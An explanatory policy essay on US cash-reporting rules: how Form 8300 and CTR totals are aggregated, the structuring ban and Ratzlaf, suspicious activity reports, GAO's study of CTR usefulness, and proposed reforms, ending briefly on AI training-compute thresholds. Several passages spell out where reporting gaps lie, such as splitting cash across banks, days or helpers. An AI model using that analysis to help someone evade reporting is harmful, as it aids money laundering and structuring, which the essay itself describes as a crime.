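| January 10 | $4,000 | $4,000 | None |
| March 12 | $5,000 | $9,000 | None |
| June 1 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $12,000, due June 16 |
| August 5 | $6,000 | $6,000 | None |
| November 20 | $5,000 | $11,000 | $11,000, due December 5 |

December 5, 2026, is a Saturday, so under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8300* (2023) the contractor has until Monday, December 7, to file the second report. If the count did not restart, he would have to report again in August and in November, because every payment after June 1 would leave the total above $10,000.

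The regulation's example follows the same steps but begins with a large payment. A business receives $11,000 on January 10 and reports it by January 25. It then receives $4,000 on February 15 and $6,000 on March 20. These total exactly $10,000, which isn't enough to require a report. On May 15 it receives $12,000. That payment would require a report by itself, but the business includes the two smaller ones and reports $22,000 by May 30.

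Counting is less simple when the first year ends without a report. Suppose the homeowner had paid $1,000 on January 10, 2026, $6,000 on December 1, 2026, and $5,000 on February 1, 2027. If the only period counted were the year after the first payment, it would end with a total of $7,000, and the February payment would begin a new count.

But the regulation also requires a report whenever payments that weren't reportable before exceed $10,000 "within a 12-month period". The IRS's *Cash Payment Reporting Regs* (1993) explained this to mean the twelve months before the latest payment, so the window moves forward with each payment. Only the old $1,000 payment falls outside the window. The December and February payments add up to $11,000, so the contractor must report them by February 16.

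A commenter on those 1993 rules asked the IRS to use calendar years, which would make records easier to keep. The IRS refused because it thought this might let some people avoid reporting. Under a calendar-year rule, a customer could have paid $9,000 in December and $9,000 in January without a report on either.

Some payments remain unreported at the end of a contract. The Tax Adviser describes a one-year equipment lease at $2,100 a month, with a $2,100 deposit, all paid in cash. The deposit and the first four payments total $10,500 on April 1, and the next five payments total $10,500 on September 1. The last three total only $6,300, so the company that owns the equipment doesn't report them. If the lease continued into a second year, those three payments would still count, and the February 1 payment would bring the total to $10,500 again.

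Under the regulation, a business that would owe two reports within 15 days "may" file a single combined one, but Hall seems to treat this as compulsory. In his example, a dispensary pays a grower $19,000 on October 1 and $23,000 on October 11. He says the grower must report $42,000, and must amend its form if it has already reported the $19,000. If the second payment instead arrives on October 17, Hall agrees that the grower files two reports.

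Refunds don't reduce the count. If a dealer takes more than $10,000 for a car and refunds the money two days later because the buyer couldn't get financing, the dealer still has to file. The IRS points out that the failed purchase may have been an attempt to launder money.

### Who is paying whom?

Payments count toward the same total only if they pass between the same payer and recipient. A payment by the payer's agent counts as the payer's, so a customer can't start a new total by sending an assistant with the next installment.

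The IRS (2021) gives the example of a husband and wife who buy two cars from a dealer at the same time for a total of $10,200 in cash. It says the dealer can treat this as one transaction or as two related ones and needs to file only one form either way. The IRS doesn't explain why the couple counts as a single payer. That question would matter more if the wife bought her car alone that afternoon with her own money.

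Hall uses tax numbers to decide whether two related companies are separate. In one of his examples, a grower and its sales subsidiary share a building and a safe. The subsidiary puts its takings in the safe, and the companies then record a transfer of more than $10,000 to the grower. The grower must report it because the money changed owners, even though nobody moved the cash. A CTR, by contrast, requires a physical transfer of currency. If the two businesses shared one tax number, Hall would treat them as a single entity moving its own funds. His test is much simpler than the one FinCEN gave banks for companies with the same owner, which depends on how the companies operate.

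Unlike a bank's domestic branches, each store or office of a business that files Form 8300 is a separate recipient. The exception is when the store or office, or a central unit that links it to the others, would have reason to know in the ordinary course of business who is paying at the other branches.

In the regulation's example, a racetrack has 100 betting windows, and a gambler bets $3,000 in cash at each of five. If nothing in the track's ordinary business links the windows, each one is a separate recipient of $3,000, and the track doesn't report the $15,000. But when two branches of a commodities broker sell a customer contracts for $7,500 and $5,000 on the same day and send the details to a central office, the broker must report the sales together. So a chain that creates a central record of its customers may have to file more reports, just as a bank does when it buys a better system.

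### Why a seller can count for longer than a bank

A seller can count payments for twelve months because it usually has a document that connects them. The contractor has a contract for the kitchen, the taxi company has a lease, and the lawyer has a file for the case. They would keep these records anyway to know what the customer still owes. The IRS's *Examination Techniques for Form 8300 Industries* (2021) says that lawyers generally keep billing records and client files, and tells examiners to look there for related payments. At car dealerships, examiners ask for the folder on each sale or lease.

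A bank's records usually show that $3,000 went into an account on March 3 and another $3,000 on April 9, but not whether both sums came from the same sale. If the bank added up all of a person's cash deposits or withdrawals over twelve months, it would mostly report ordinary activity. A café that deposits $300 in cash every business day would pass $10,000 on the 34th day, and again every 34 business days after that. Someone who withdrew $200 a week for groceries would reach $10,400 within a year.

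The seller's count avoids this because it covers only one deal or a few connected ones. The same cash can therefore lead to different results:

| Cash from one person | Deposited at a bank with a 4 p.m. cutoff | Paid to a coin dealer |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 at 3 p.m. on Monday and $5,000 at 10 a.m. on Tuesday | No report | Report |
| $9,000 on each of three successive days | No report | Report if the dealer knows or has reason to know that the sales are connected |
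| $1,000 a month under one contract | No report | Report after the eleventh payment |
| $6,000 in March and $6,000 in July, for unrelated purposes | No report | No report |

Court clerks must file Form 8300 when they receive more than $10,000 in cash as bail for certain crimes. They also total payments by obligation, so they add up installments on one bail requirement but don't have to combine payments for separate ones.

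### "Reason to know" and "knowledge"

A bank only has to aggregate transactions that it knows belong together. Lawyers generally say that a person has "reason to know" something if a reasonable person with the same information would have realized it.

The difference matters when an employee has the relevant facts but doesn't put them together. Suppose a donor tells a trustee that he plans to give $45,000 to a trust and then makes five cash contributions of $9,000. The regulation treats these as one transaction if the trustee knows or has reason to know of the plan. Forgetting the conversation would not be a defense, and the IRS would not need to prove willful blindness.

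A business has to add together a customer's purchases within 24 hours even if it has no reason to know that they are connected. If one salesman sells a customer a $9,000 motorcycle in the morning and another sells him a second one in the afternoon, the dealer has to report $18,000, even if neither salesman knows about the other's sale. A bank with no system to match two such deposits would not have to report them.

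The IRS sometimes extends "reason to know" further than the regulation does. In an example from its manual for examiners, a lawyer receives 22 money orders of $500 each, which the client bought from five different businesses. The IRS considers the pattern a sign of avoidance that the lawyer should have noticed, so it counts the $11,000 as cash. But legal services aren't a designated reporting transaction, so under the regulation the money orders count only if the lawyer "knows" that the client is using them to avoid a report. A lawyer who receives 22 money orders might well know, but the examiner should have to show that the lawyer did.

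Lower penalties for honest mistakes make the wider duty less harsh. The Tax Adviser put the ordinary penalty for 2021 at $280 per missing form, which a business could avoid by showing reasonable cause. If the business intentionally disregarded the rule, the penalty was at least $28,550 and could reach $114,000, depending on how much cash it had received. Courts have generally required willful conduct for the larger penalty, not just carelessness or a poor compliance system. A seller who failed to notice that transactions were connected, but should have, still has to file the report but is likely to pay only the smaller penalty.

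## What does the count leave out?

Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 in cash at her bank on Tuesday and another $9,000 on Wednesday. The bank doesn't have to file a CTR, even if the same teller takes both deposits and remembers the first, because they fall on different business days. Under FinCEN's *Reports of transactions in currency*, the same $18,000 can fall inside or outside the duty to file, depending on the institution, the business day and what the bank knows about the people involved. In each row below, it arrives as two deposits of $9,000:

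| Institution | Business day | Person | Must a bank file a CTR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | Tuesday | The bank knows that one customer made both deposits | Yes |
| One bank | Tuesday | One customer made both deposits, but the bank doesn't connect them | No |
| One bank | Tuesday | Two people made the deposits, and the bank knows that both acted for the same third person | Yes |
| One bank | Tuesday | Two people made the deposits for a third person whom the bank doesn't know about | No |
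| One bank | Tuesday and Wednesday | The bank knows that one customer made both deposits | No |
| Two banks | Tuesday | Each bank knows its customer | No |

Better information changes the answer only in the second and fourth rows. If the bank connects the two deposits, or learns of the hidden principal, it has a total to report. In the last row, even if the customer told the second bank about her deposit at the first, the second bank would still count only $9,000, because no institution has a duty to add up one person's cash across banks.

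Androphy called the 1987 regulations an incomplete solution because they didn't cover cash that a launderer spread over several days or several banks. Congress had already dealt with such cases in a different way.

### A ban with no window

The structuring ban of October 1986 is section 5324 of title 31. The current U.S. Code text, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bars anyone acting for the purpose of evading a CTR from causing a financial institution to omit a required report or file a false one. It also bars them from structuring a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions". Attempts are also crimes. Parallel paragraphs set similar bans on evading Form 8300 and the reports on currency that people carry across the border.

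The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison. It rises to ten if the person was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The twelve-month period applies only to sentencing, and the crime itself has no aggregation window.

FinCEN's regulations define structuring just as broadly. A person can commit it alone or with others, with any amount of currency, at one or more institutions and on one or more days. Splitting the $18,000 is therefore a crime in every row of the table, including the two in which the bank files a CTR anyway, but only if the person does it to keep a bank from reporting the money.

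The Senate Judiciary Committee used the same sum to explain the bill in 1986. Its example was a person who turns $18,000 in currency into two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, so that the banks won't have to report it. The committee added that splitting $2,000 into four $500 transactions would not be an offense, because no bank would have had to report a single $2,000 transaction.

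Androphy noticed a problem with the clause that prohibits causing a bank not to file a report. The bank must file only if it knows that the transactions belong together, and if it knows that and still doesn't file, it is hard to see how the customer caused the failure. The structuring clause avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the bank had to report anything.

### Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

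The ban on structuring depends on proof of purpose. For a few months in 1994, after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ratzlaf v. United States*, it also required proof that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a Nevada casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks.

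He returned with eight checks for $9,500 each, totaling $76,000, each from a different bank. At some banks, he and his wife had tried to buy one check each but canceled when the bank said it would have to file a report. The count worked as Treasury intended inside each bank, and none of the eight purchases was large enough to require a CTR.

Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' reporting duty and meant to avoid a report. The trial judge told the jury that the government didn't have to prove he knew structuring was illegal, and the jury convicted him. The Ninth Circuit agreed, and nine other appeals courts had ruled the same way in similar cases.

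The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. At the time, criminal penalties applied only to people who violated the ban "willfully". The majority reasoned that this word would add nothing if intent to evade reports were enough to convict, so the government had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. It was also not convinced that splitting cash is obviously wrong. Its examples included a business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, because she thinks CTRs attract tax audits, and a depositor who fears that the bank's reports will attract burglars. Customers could not count on their banks to warn them, because in 1989 Treasury withdrew a proposed rule that would have required banks to tell customers about the ban.

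Justice Blackmun, in dissent, rejected the comparison with ordinary tax planning because people are expected to arrange their affairs around tax thresholds, whereas someone who evades a CTR deprives the government of the information the law exists to collect. He predicted that prosecution would become difficult or impossible in most cases. The majority replied that juries could infer a defendant's knowledge from the defendant's conduct.

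In the short run, Blackmun was closer to the truth. According to *Structuring*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, many pending prosecutions had to end because agents had generally not collected evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. The decision also applied retroactively, and people with earlier convictions filed a large number of petitions. Congress responded within nine months by removing the willfulness requirement from structuring prosecutions, effective September 23, 1994.

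Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report. The cash itself can be lawful, and the government never claimed that Ratzlaf's wasn't. The business owner who splits her deposits because she fears an audit is therefore probably committing a crime. Blackmun doubted that the ban covered her, since a person with legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits isn't structuring, but avoiding an audit is hardly such a reason.

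### Reporting a suspicion

The government learns of structuring mainly through suspicious activity reports (SARs). Congress authorized these reports in 1992, and FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) required banks to file them with Treasury. The current rule, the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers a transaction that "involves or aggregates at least $5,000" if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that it is meant to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. The bank normally has 30 days to file and may not tell the customer about the report.

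A SAR therefore doesn't require a total above $10,000, and a single $9,000 deposit is large enough. Nor does the bank need the knowledge that triggers a CTR, because a reason to suspect is enough. The rule also covers attempted transactions, so a bank that saw a couple cancel two $9,500 checks after hearing about a report would now have good grounds to file.

SARs also cover structuring that the one-day window misses. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling that answered an institution's letter, addresses a customer who deposits amounts such as $9,900 on several days to avoid a CTR. The bank doesn't add these deposits together, but its monitoring should be able to detect the structuring. How closely it must monitor depends on its products, locations and customers.

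The pattern is easier to detect than the reason for it. *Appendix G* of FFIEC's examiners' manual gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume that this is structuring, and may need to look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer. FinCEN and four banking regulators went further in October 2025, stating in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* that a series of transactions near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, and that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file one.

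Sometimes a bank can also see that a customer split cash somewhere else. The FFIEC describes consecutively numbered money orders that arrive in groups totaling less than $10,000 or $3,000, often in the same handwriting. The bank that receives them never handled the cash, but it can report its suspicions.

### Where two halves could meet

If a customer deposits $9,000 in cash at each of two banks on the same day, each deposit looks ordinary to the bank that receives it. Someone would have to combine the two banks' information to see the pattern.

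Banks can share information with one another under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) explains that institutions registered with FinCEN may exchange information about people and organizations to identify or report suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Sharing is voluntary. A safe harbor protects participants from liability, according to Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026).

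Suppose a customer buys a $9,000 cashier's check with cash at Bank A and deposits it at Bank B together with $9,000 in currency. An employee at Bank B suspects money laundering and asks Bank A how the customer paid for the check. If both banks are registered, Bank A may answer, and both then know that $18,000 in cash is involved. Neither bank has to file a CTR, because each received only $9,000 in currency, but they can prepare a joint SAR.

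FinCEN issued a fact sheet on such sharing in June 2026, confirming that institutions may share information about suspected fraud, including in real time. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes that the fact sheet doesn't change the law, and that a bank still can't reveal that it has filed a SAR. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the Bank Policy Institute welcomed the clarification but wants Congress to write the protection into law. Even with firmer protection, section 314(b) would do little about two ordinary-looking deposits, because an institution has no reason to ask about a deposit until it suspects something.

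FinCEN's database is the other place where the two halves could meet. It holds CTRs and SARs from every institution, and an investigator can search them all at once. Nine federal agencies also download the reports and combine them with their own data, as GAO found. But the database contains only what institutions have reported. Assuming that neither bank files a SAR, it would show the following about a man who deposits cash at two banks on the same day:

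| Deposit at Bank A | Deposit at Bank B | Cash he deposited | Cash visible in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| $9,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 | None |

The database can link large transactions that nobody tried to hide, but not the two halves of a sum that someone split to stay below the reporting threshold.

FinCEN can require reports of smaller sums by temporarily lowering the threshold in a limited area. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes an order, in effect until March 1, 2027, that requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to file CTRs on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. If a customer took $9,000 to each of two covered businesses, each would have to report its transaction, and a search of the reports could find the full $18,000.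 The structuring ban also covers attempts to evade such an order.

### A narrow count and a broad ban

The rules thus combine a mechanical count that has a narrow window with a ban on evasion that has none. SARs connect the two:

| | CTR count | SAR | Structuring ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The institution | The institution | Anyone |
| Transactions covered | Its own | Its own | At any number of institutions |
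| Period | One business day | No fixed period | No limit |
| Amount | More than $10,000 | At least $5,000 | Any |
| State of mind | The bank knows that the transactions are by or for one person | The bank has at least a reason to suspect evasion | The person intends to evade a report |

There is a good case for dividing the work this way. A bank can leave the count to a computer, because the count covers only its own transactions and nobody has to judge why the customer made them. A count across banks would need much more information. Any $3,000 deposit might be part of a larger total, so banks would have to report small deposits to a central body that could match them by person, and most of those deposits would belong to people whose totals never come near $10,000.

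A longer window wouldn't remove the problem either. If banks counted over a week, a customer could wait until the next week to bring the rest. The structuring ban has no such window because it depends on why the person split the money, so it doesn't apply to a customer who just happens to have $9,000 to deposit twice.

The objection to the ban on structuring is that it depends on the customer's purpose, which is harder to establish than a total. Bank staff have to guess at that purpose, and prosecutors and juries later have to judge it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that Treasury Under Secretary Hurley has called the time and money banks spend on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

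Courts also find purpose hard to determine. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a case about a man who was given a large amount of cash by an elderly woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house. He deposited it in amounts under $10,000, and the government tried to confiscate it. He said he wanted to respect her privacy and feared that burglars would learn about the money. A trial judge ruled for the government without a trial, but an appeals court reversed because a jury might believe him. Even if he did fear burglars, though, that fear may have led him to try to prevent the report.

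The objection is strongest when a customer splits cash between banks. If she spreads it over several days at one bank, the bank's records at least show a pattern that an employee can question. If she uses two banks, the ban still applies, but there may be no report to start an investigation unless somebody talks or one of the banks becomes suspicious.

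## Are the combined reports useful, and how might the rules be simplified?

In its December 2024 study, GAO examined whether CTRs are as useful to investigators as the Bank Secrecy Act requires. It analyzed FinCEN's data on about 167 million CTRs from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and interviewed staff at 13 banks and credit unions. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, and 197 (60%) responded.

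State and local agencies were more likely to respond than federal ones, so GAO weighted the answers to correct for the difference. The 13 institutions are too few to represent the industry, so their comments show problems with the rules but not how common those problems are.

### How many reports do investigators open?

Over the ten years, law enforcement agencies accessed about 9.1 million of the CTRs, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's online portal. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems, but most of those systems didn't have access records covering the whole decade. GAO could combine the two sources only for fiscal year 2023, when agencies accessed about 4 million of the decade's reports, or less than 3%.

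Over the decade, law enforcement almost certainly accessed more than the 5.4% of CTRs that the House Financial Services Committee reported in June 2026. That figure leaves out access through agencies' own systems, which some agencies use far more than the portal. IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), for example, recorded about 3.6 million accesses in its own system in 2023 and only about 122,000 through the portal.

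Access counts can also overstate or understate how much investigators use the reports. IRS-CI's system records an access whenever an investigator loads a page that includes information from a CTR, even if the investigator was looking at something else on the page. Portal users can download up to 5,000 reports at a time without reading any of them. But the count leaves out investigators who read part of a report in the portal's search results without opening it, and it includes only one access when an investigator downloads a report and a whole team studies it.

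Even a perfect count of how often CTRs are used wouldn't settle whether they are worth filing. Investigators mostly use them as a database for looking up suspects. Nobody knows in advance which names investigators will need, so most reports would never be read even if the database worked well. In the survey, an estimated 96% of agencies had used CTRs since January 2021, and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions.

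On the other hand, 90% of agencies said they could have used ordinary SARs instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. For SARs on structuring, the figures were 88% and 60%. The structuring answers are hard to take at face value, since most of those SARs are filed only because customers try to avoid a CTR.

### What do investigators gain from aggregation?

About 52% of the agencies GAO asked said that adding up transactions over a business day was very important to the usefulness of CTRs, and another 38% said it was somewhat important. The answers were nearly the same for adding up transactions across business and personal accounts. 68% of agencies expected to be worse off if CTRs continued without any aggregation, and 22% expected no effect.

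The agencies' answers to another pair of GAO questions suggest how much they value aggregation. About 52% thought a lower reporting threshold would help them, and 20% thought it would hurt. When GAO asked about lowering the threshold and also ending aggregation, only 16% expected to benefit and 60% expected harm.

Officials at the Drug Enforcement Administration said that most drug sellers try to keep their transactions below $10,000 but may inadvertently create a pattern that leads to an aggregated CTR or a SAR.

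Access figures can't measure some of the benefit of aggregation. It forces a customer who wants to avoid a report to use more days, more banks or more people, and each of these adds effort and gives someone another chance to become suspicious. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed made a similar argument for CTRs in general. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, though some involved attempts to avoid other rules.

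### The IRS investigators' figures

IRS-CI complained that GAO's study didn't accurately convey the value of CTRs, and in February 2026 it published its own figures for fiscal year 2025. According to IRS (2026), 66.8% of the investigations it opened that year had a CTR on a primary subject. Of those, 89.1% had at least one aggregated CTR on a primary subject. Aggregated reports were therefore on file in about 60% of all the investigations opened.

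IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) provides better evidence on aggregation than GAO's access figures, but it doesn't isolate what aggregation contributes. It defines an aggregated CTR as one that combines several cash transactions totaling over $10,000 in a business day "for the same customer". The definition doesn't separate conductor totals from beneficiary totals. It also seems to include a report that combines deposits of $12,000 and $3,000, even though the $12,000 deposit would have required a report on its own.

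The figures also lack a comparison with people whom IRS-CI doesn't investigate. Suppose that 30% of all CTRs are aggregated and that a typical suspect appears on six CTRs. Even if suspects' reports are no different from anyone else's, the chance that at least one of the six is aggregated is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

A rate of 89.1% could therefore just mean that suspects tend to have several CTRs each. Many of them probably run businesses that handle cash.

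A CTR on file may also not have contributed to the case. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act report of any kind. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, so CTRs started about 1% of all investigations. In the few investigations that rested solely on a CTR, 67% or 74% of primary subjects, depending on the period, had an aggregated CTR below $20,000.

### Reports with hundreds of parties

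Investigators value aggregation but don't always like the reports it produces. One large bank told GAO that it encounters CTRs involving more than 750 people or businesses. The bank splits these reports by region to capture all the details.

Officials at some federal agencies and at over half of the state and local agencies GAO interviewed said large aggregated CTRs can be hard to review and aren't necessarily useful. Officials at Customs and Border Protection and at a center that combines data for federal drug and organized crime task forces said these reports may merge unrelated transactions, which makes it difficult to trace the money.

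For example, the courier deposited $6,000 for a florist and $6,000 for a bakery. The CTR on his deposits names both shops, although the courier is their only connection. An investigator who searches for the bakery will also find the florist's deposit.

GAO's access data seem at first to contradict the complaint, because agencies opened the largest reports most often:

| Parties on the report | CTRs filed, fiscal years 2014–2023 | Share accessed through the portal |
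|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 164,313,175 | 5.3% |
| 6 to 50 | 3,039,961 | 12.7% |
| 51 to 500 | 74,735 | 66.6% |
| More than 500 | 5,042 | 95.3% |

GAO warned against concluding that reports with more parties are more useful, since they may simply contain more names for a search to match. A rough calculation supports this warning. Suppose that reports with one to five parties have two on average, and that every party is equally likely to match an investigator's search. An access rate of 5.3% then implies a chance of about 2.7% per party. For a report with *n* parties, the chance that someone opens it is

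1 − (1 − 0.027)ⁿ.

This calculation gives about 15% for a report with 6 parties and 75% for one with 51. The actual rates were 12.7% for reports with 6 to 50 parties and 66.6% for those with 51 to 500. The number of names could explain the whole pattern, even if nobody found the large reports especially helpful. The calculation assumes an average of two parties, a figure GAO didn't publish.

Very large reports are also rare. About one CTR in 2,100 had more than 50 parties, and 98% had one to five. The investigators' complaint is probably justified, but it is not a strong argument against aggregation as a whole.

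### What banks find difficult

Many representatives of financial institutions told GAO that totaling transactions by conductor was a key challenge. The conductor is often not the bank's customer, for example when an employee deposits a shop's takings. The bank must then either collect that person's details at the counter or research them afterward. Some people refuse, and others leave. Because banks disagree about when tellers should start asking, some collect personal information on small deposits that never lead to a CTR.

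Smaller institutions have a different problem. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, said in a letter to Treasury, *Follow-Up to Currency Transaction Report (CTR) and Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Roundtable* (2025), that matching members' transactions across branches is often manual and slow. Casinos sometimes have to use surveillance to connect a gambler's transactions. Gaming industry representatives told GAO that reviewing and aggregating one day's CTRs usually takes 7 to 12 hours, and up to two days in peak periods.

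Software makes aggregation easier, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the work. All four vendors GAO interviewed said automated systems find and add up transactions better than tellers do. Three bank and credit union representatives said automation had increased the number of CTRs, particularly aggregated ones, and staff still review many of these by hand.

The cost of aggregation is hard to determine. GAO calculated from FinCEN's 2020 estimates that a CTR costs about $3.40 on average. Three bank and credit union representatives found FinCEN's estimates reasonable, while others put the cost at between $10 and $81. None of these figures separates the cost of aggregation from the other costs of a CTR.

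### Who wants which change?

Representatives of two banks suggested to GAO that the rules require totals by beneficiary only. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements but didn't choose a particular change. The American Bankers Association's position statement, *Bank Secrecy Act Reform*, calls for reform of "complex aggregation requirements" but doesn't explain what should replace them. The credit unions' letter doesn't propose a specific change to aggregation either.

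GAO also asked the 13 banks and credit unions which alternative to the current system would reduce their burden most. The table sets the main proposals against the answers from law enforcement:

| Proposal | Support | Agencies that expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Total by beneficiary only | Two banks | GAO didn't ask |
| Simplify or clarify the rules | GAO, FinCEN and the bankers' association | GAO didn't ask |
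| Keep CTRs but end aggregation | Some banks or credit unions | 68% |
| Send FinCEN data on every cash transaction | Six of 13 banks and credit unions | 55% |
| Replace CTRs with SARs | Seven of 13 banks and credit unions | 75% |

No organization seems to have argued expressly for keeping both conductor and beneficiary totals. Law enforcement agencies come closest, since they oppose ending aggregation, but it is unclear whether they would object to losing only the conductor totals.

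If banks sent FinCEN every cash transaction, FinCEN, instead of the banks, would have to add them up. It could then total transactions across banks, but it would have to collect a great many small ones.

Even clarifying the rules would favor one side. FinCEN could tell banks that they need not identify the conductors of transactions below $10,000. This would save tellers time, but banks would connect fewer of the deposits that a conductor makes for different customers. Or FinCEN could require identification from a lower amount, such as $500. This would make conductor totals more complete but increase the burden that banks complain about.

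Most of the public debate concerns the $10,000 threshold rather than the aggregation rules. Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that senior Treasury officials may act to raise the threshold.

### What beneficiary-only totals would lose

Under the banks' proposal, a bank would file a CTR when *For(p, d)* exceeds $10,000 and would no longer calculate *By(p, d)*. Suppose that in each case below the bank knows who made every deposit that day and takes each one to be for the account holder:

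| Deposits in one business day | Largest conductor total | Largest beneficiary total | CTR now | CTR with beneficiary totals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three employees deposit $4,000 each for one shop | $4,000 | $12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A courier deposits $6,000 for a florist and $6,000 for a bakery | $12,000 | $6,000 | Yes | No |
| The owner of a restaurant company deposits $6,000 for the company and $5,000 for herself | $11,000 | $6,000 | Yes | No |
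| A man deposits $9,000 into each of five acquaintances' accounts | $45,000 | $9,000 | Yes | No |

Losing the report on the courier would do little harm. It mostly documents his job, and this kind of report merges unrelated transactions.

The restaurant owner's report could be more useful, because the two deposits together are a lead if she is keeping some of the restaurant's takings and leaving them off its tax return. Officials told GAO that CTRs had helped in cases of retail businesses underreporting their cash receipts. Reporting would also depend more on the restaurant's legal form than it does now. If she ran it as a sole proprietor, both deposits would be on her behalf, and the bank would still report $11,000.

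The man with five acquaintances would gain the most, because he would no longer need them to carry the cash. The bank might still file a SAR, but only if someone became suspicious.

The remaining reports could also become less informative. An estimated 88% of agencies at least occasionally used details about people who conducted transactions for someone else. IRS-CI officials said a CTR may identify such a person when the bank's other records don't. A bank would still have to identify an employee who deposits $12,000 at once. But it would have less reason to identify people who make smaller deposits, so more aggregated reports would name only the account holder.

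The practical loss would be smaller than it appears in the table, because banks that ask for conductors' names only above $10,000 already miss most totals like the courier's. These banks nearly follow a beneficiary-only rule already, while competitors that also collect names for smaller transactions do extra work.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many reports the proposal would eliminate. FinCEN could probably produce one, because each CTR lists the parties' roles and amounts. The agency could identify past reports in which only a conductor's total exceeded $10,000 and check how often investigators opened them. Most of these reports list few names, so the result would be less distorted than GAO's comparison by number of parties.

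A narrower change, requiring banks to calculate conductor totals only for their own customers, might keep most of the benefit. Banks would no longer have to research strangers such as the courier, and the restaurant owner's deposits would still be added together because she has an account. But the man with five acquaintances could avoid having his deposits added together by keeping his own account at another bank, so the change would still weaken the rule against people who plan ahead.

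### Reviews that were due in January 2022

Before GAO's study, Congress asked for a review of these questions. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, and gave Treasury a year to complete two reviews of CTRs and report the results. Section 6204 covers the reporting requirements, including possible improvements to aggregation for businesses with common ownership. It also requires Treasury to propose rules, as appropriate, to reduce unnecessary burdens. Section 6205 covers the dollar thresholds, including those for aggregated transactions.

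Treasury had completed neither review by July 2024. FinCEN officials cited competing priorities, including other work that the same act required. They told GAO they were gathering views on whether conductor and beneficiary totals were both useful.

In December 2024, FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendation to simplify and clarify aggregation. In a June 2025 letter, it repeated its agreement and said it was doing the analysis needed for the two overdue reports. The same month, Deputy Treasury Secretary Michael Faulkender previewed changes to streamline CTRs and SARs, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2025*.

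Treasury then held a roundtable on August 13, 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Advocating for modernizing CTR, SAR reporting thresholds* reports that four financial trade associations met Treasury leaders and federal law enforcement agencies, including the FBI. The participants discussed aggregation, and community banks shared the credit unions' complaint about manual work. They disagreed about whether most CTRs have much value for investigators. In its letter afterward, America's Credit Unions suggested a simplified "CTR-Lite" for long-standing, low-risk members and more time for small institutions to file. Neither proposal would change which transactions a credit union must add together.

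On September 9, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told a House subcommittee that the bureau was "actively exploring" ways to streamline the reports, according to Orrick's *FinCEN director signals AML reporting reform and highlights priorities in congressional testimony* (2025). When GAO asked FinCEN that month what it had done about GAO's recommendations on the CTR form, officials referred to her testimony. GAO recorded nothing beyond the June letter for the aggregation recommendation, which it still listed as open in June 2026.

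By early December 2026, almost five years after the deadline for the reviews, FinCEN doesn't appear to have proposed any change to how banks add transactions together. It did make progress on other rules that year. In April, it proposed an overhaul of institutions' anti-money-laundering programs. In August, it made US companies' exemption from ownership reporting permanent, as Morrison Foerster reported. Its November proposal on customer due diligence would not change the aggregation rule.

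## Do rules on AI computing power add up use across accounts, providers and time?

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to models that took more than a set amount of computing power to train. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used while it learns from large amounts of data. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, give two reasons for using compute as a threshold. Models trained with more of it are usually more capable, and the companies that rent out chips already measure it for billing. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

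Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Egan and Heim note that some smaller models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and that better methods may produce the same results with fewer operations. They want the government to review the compute threshold regularly, whereas Treasury has kept its cash-reporting threshold at $10,000 since 1972.

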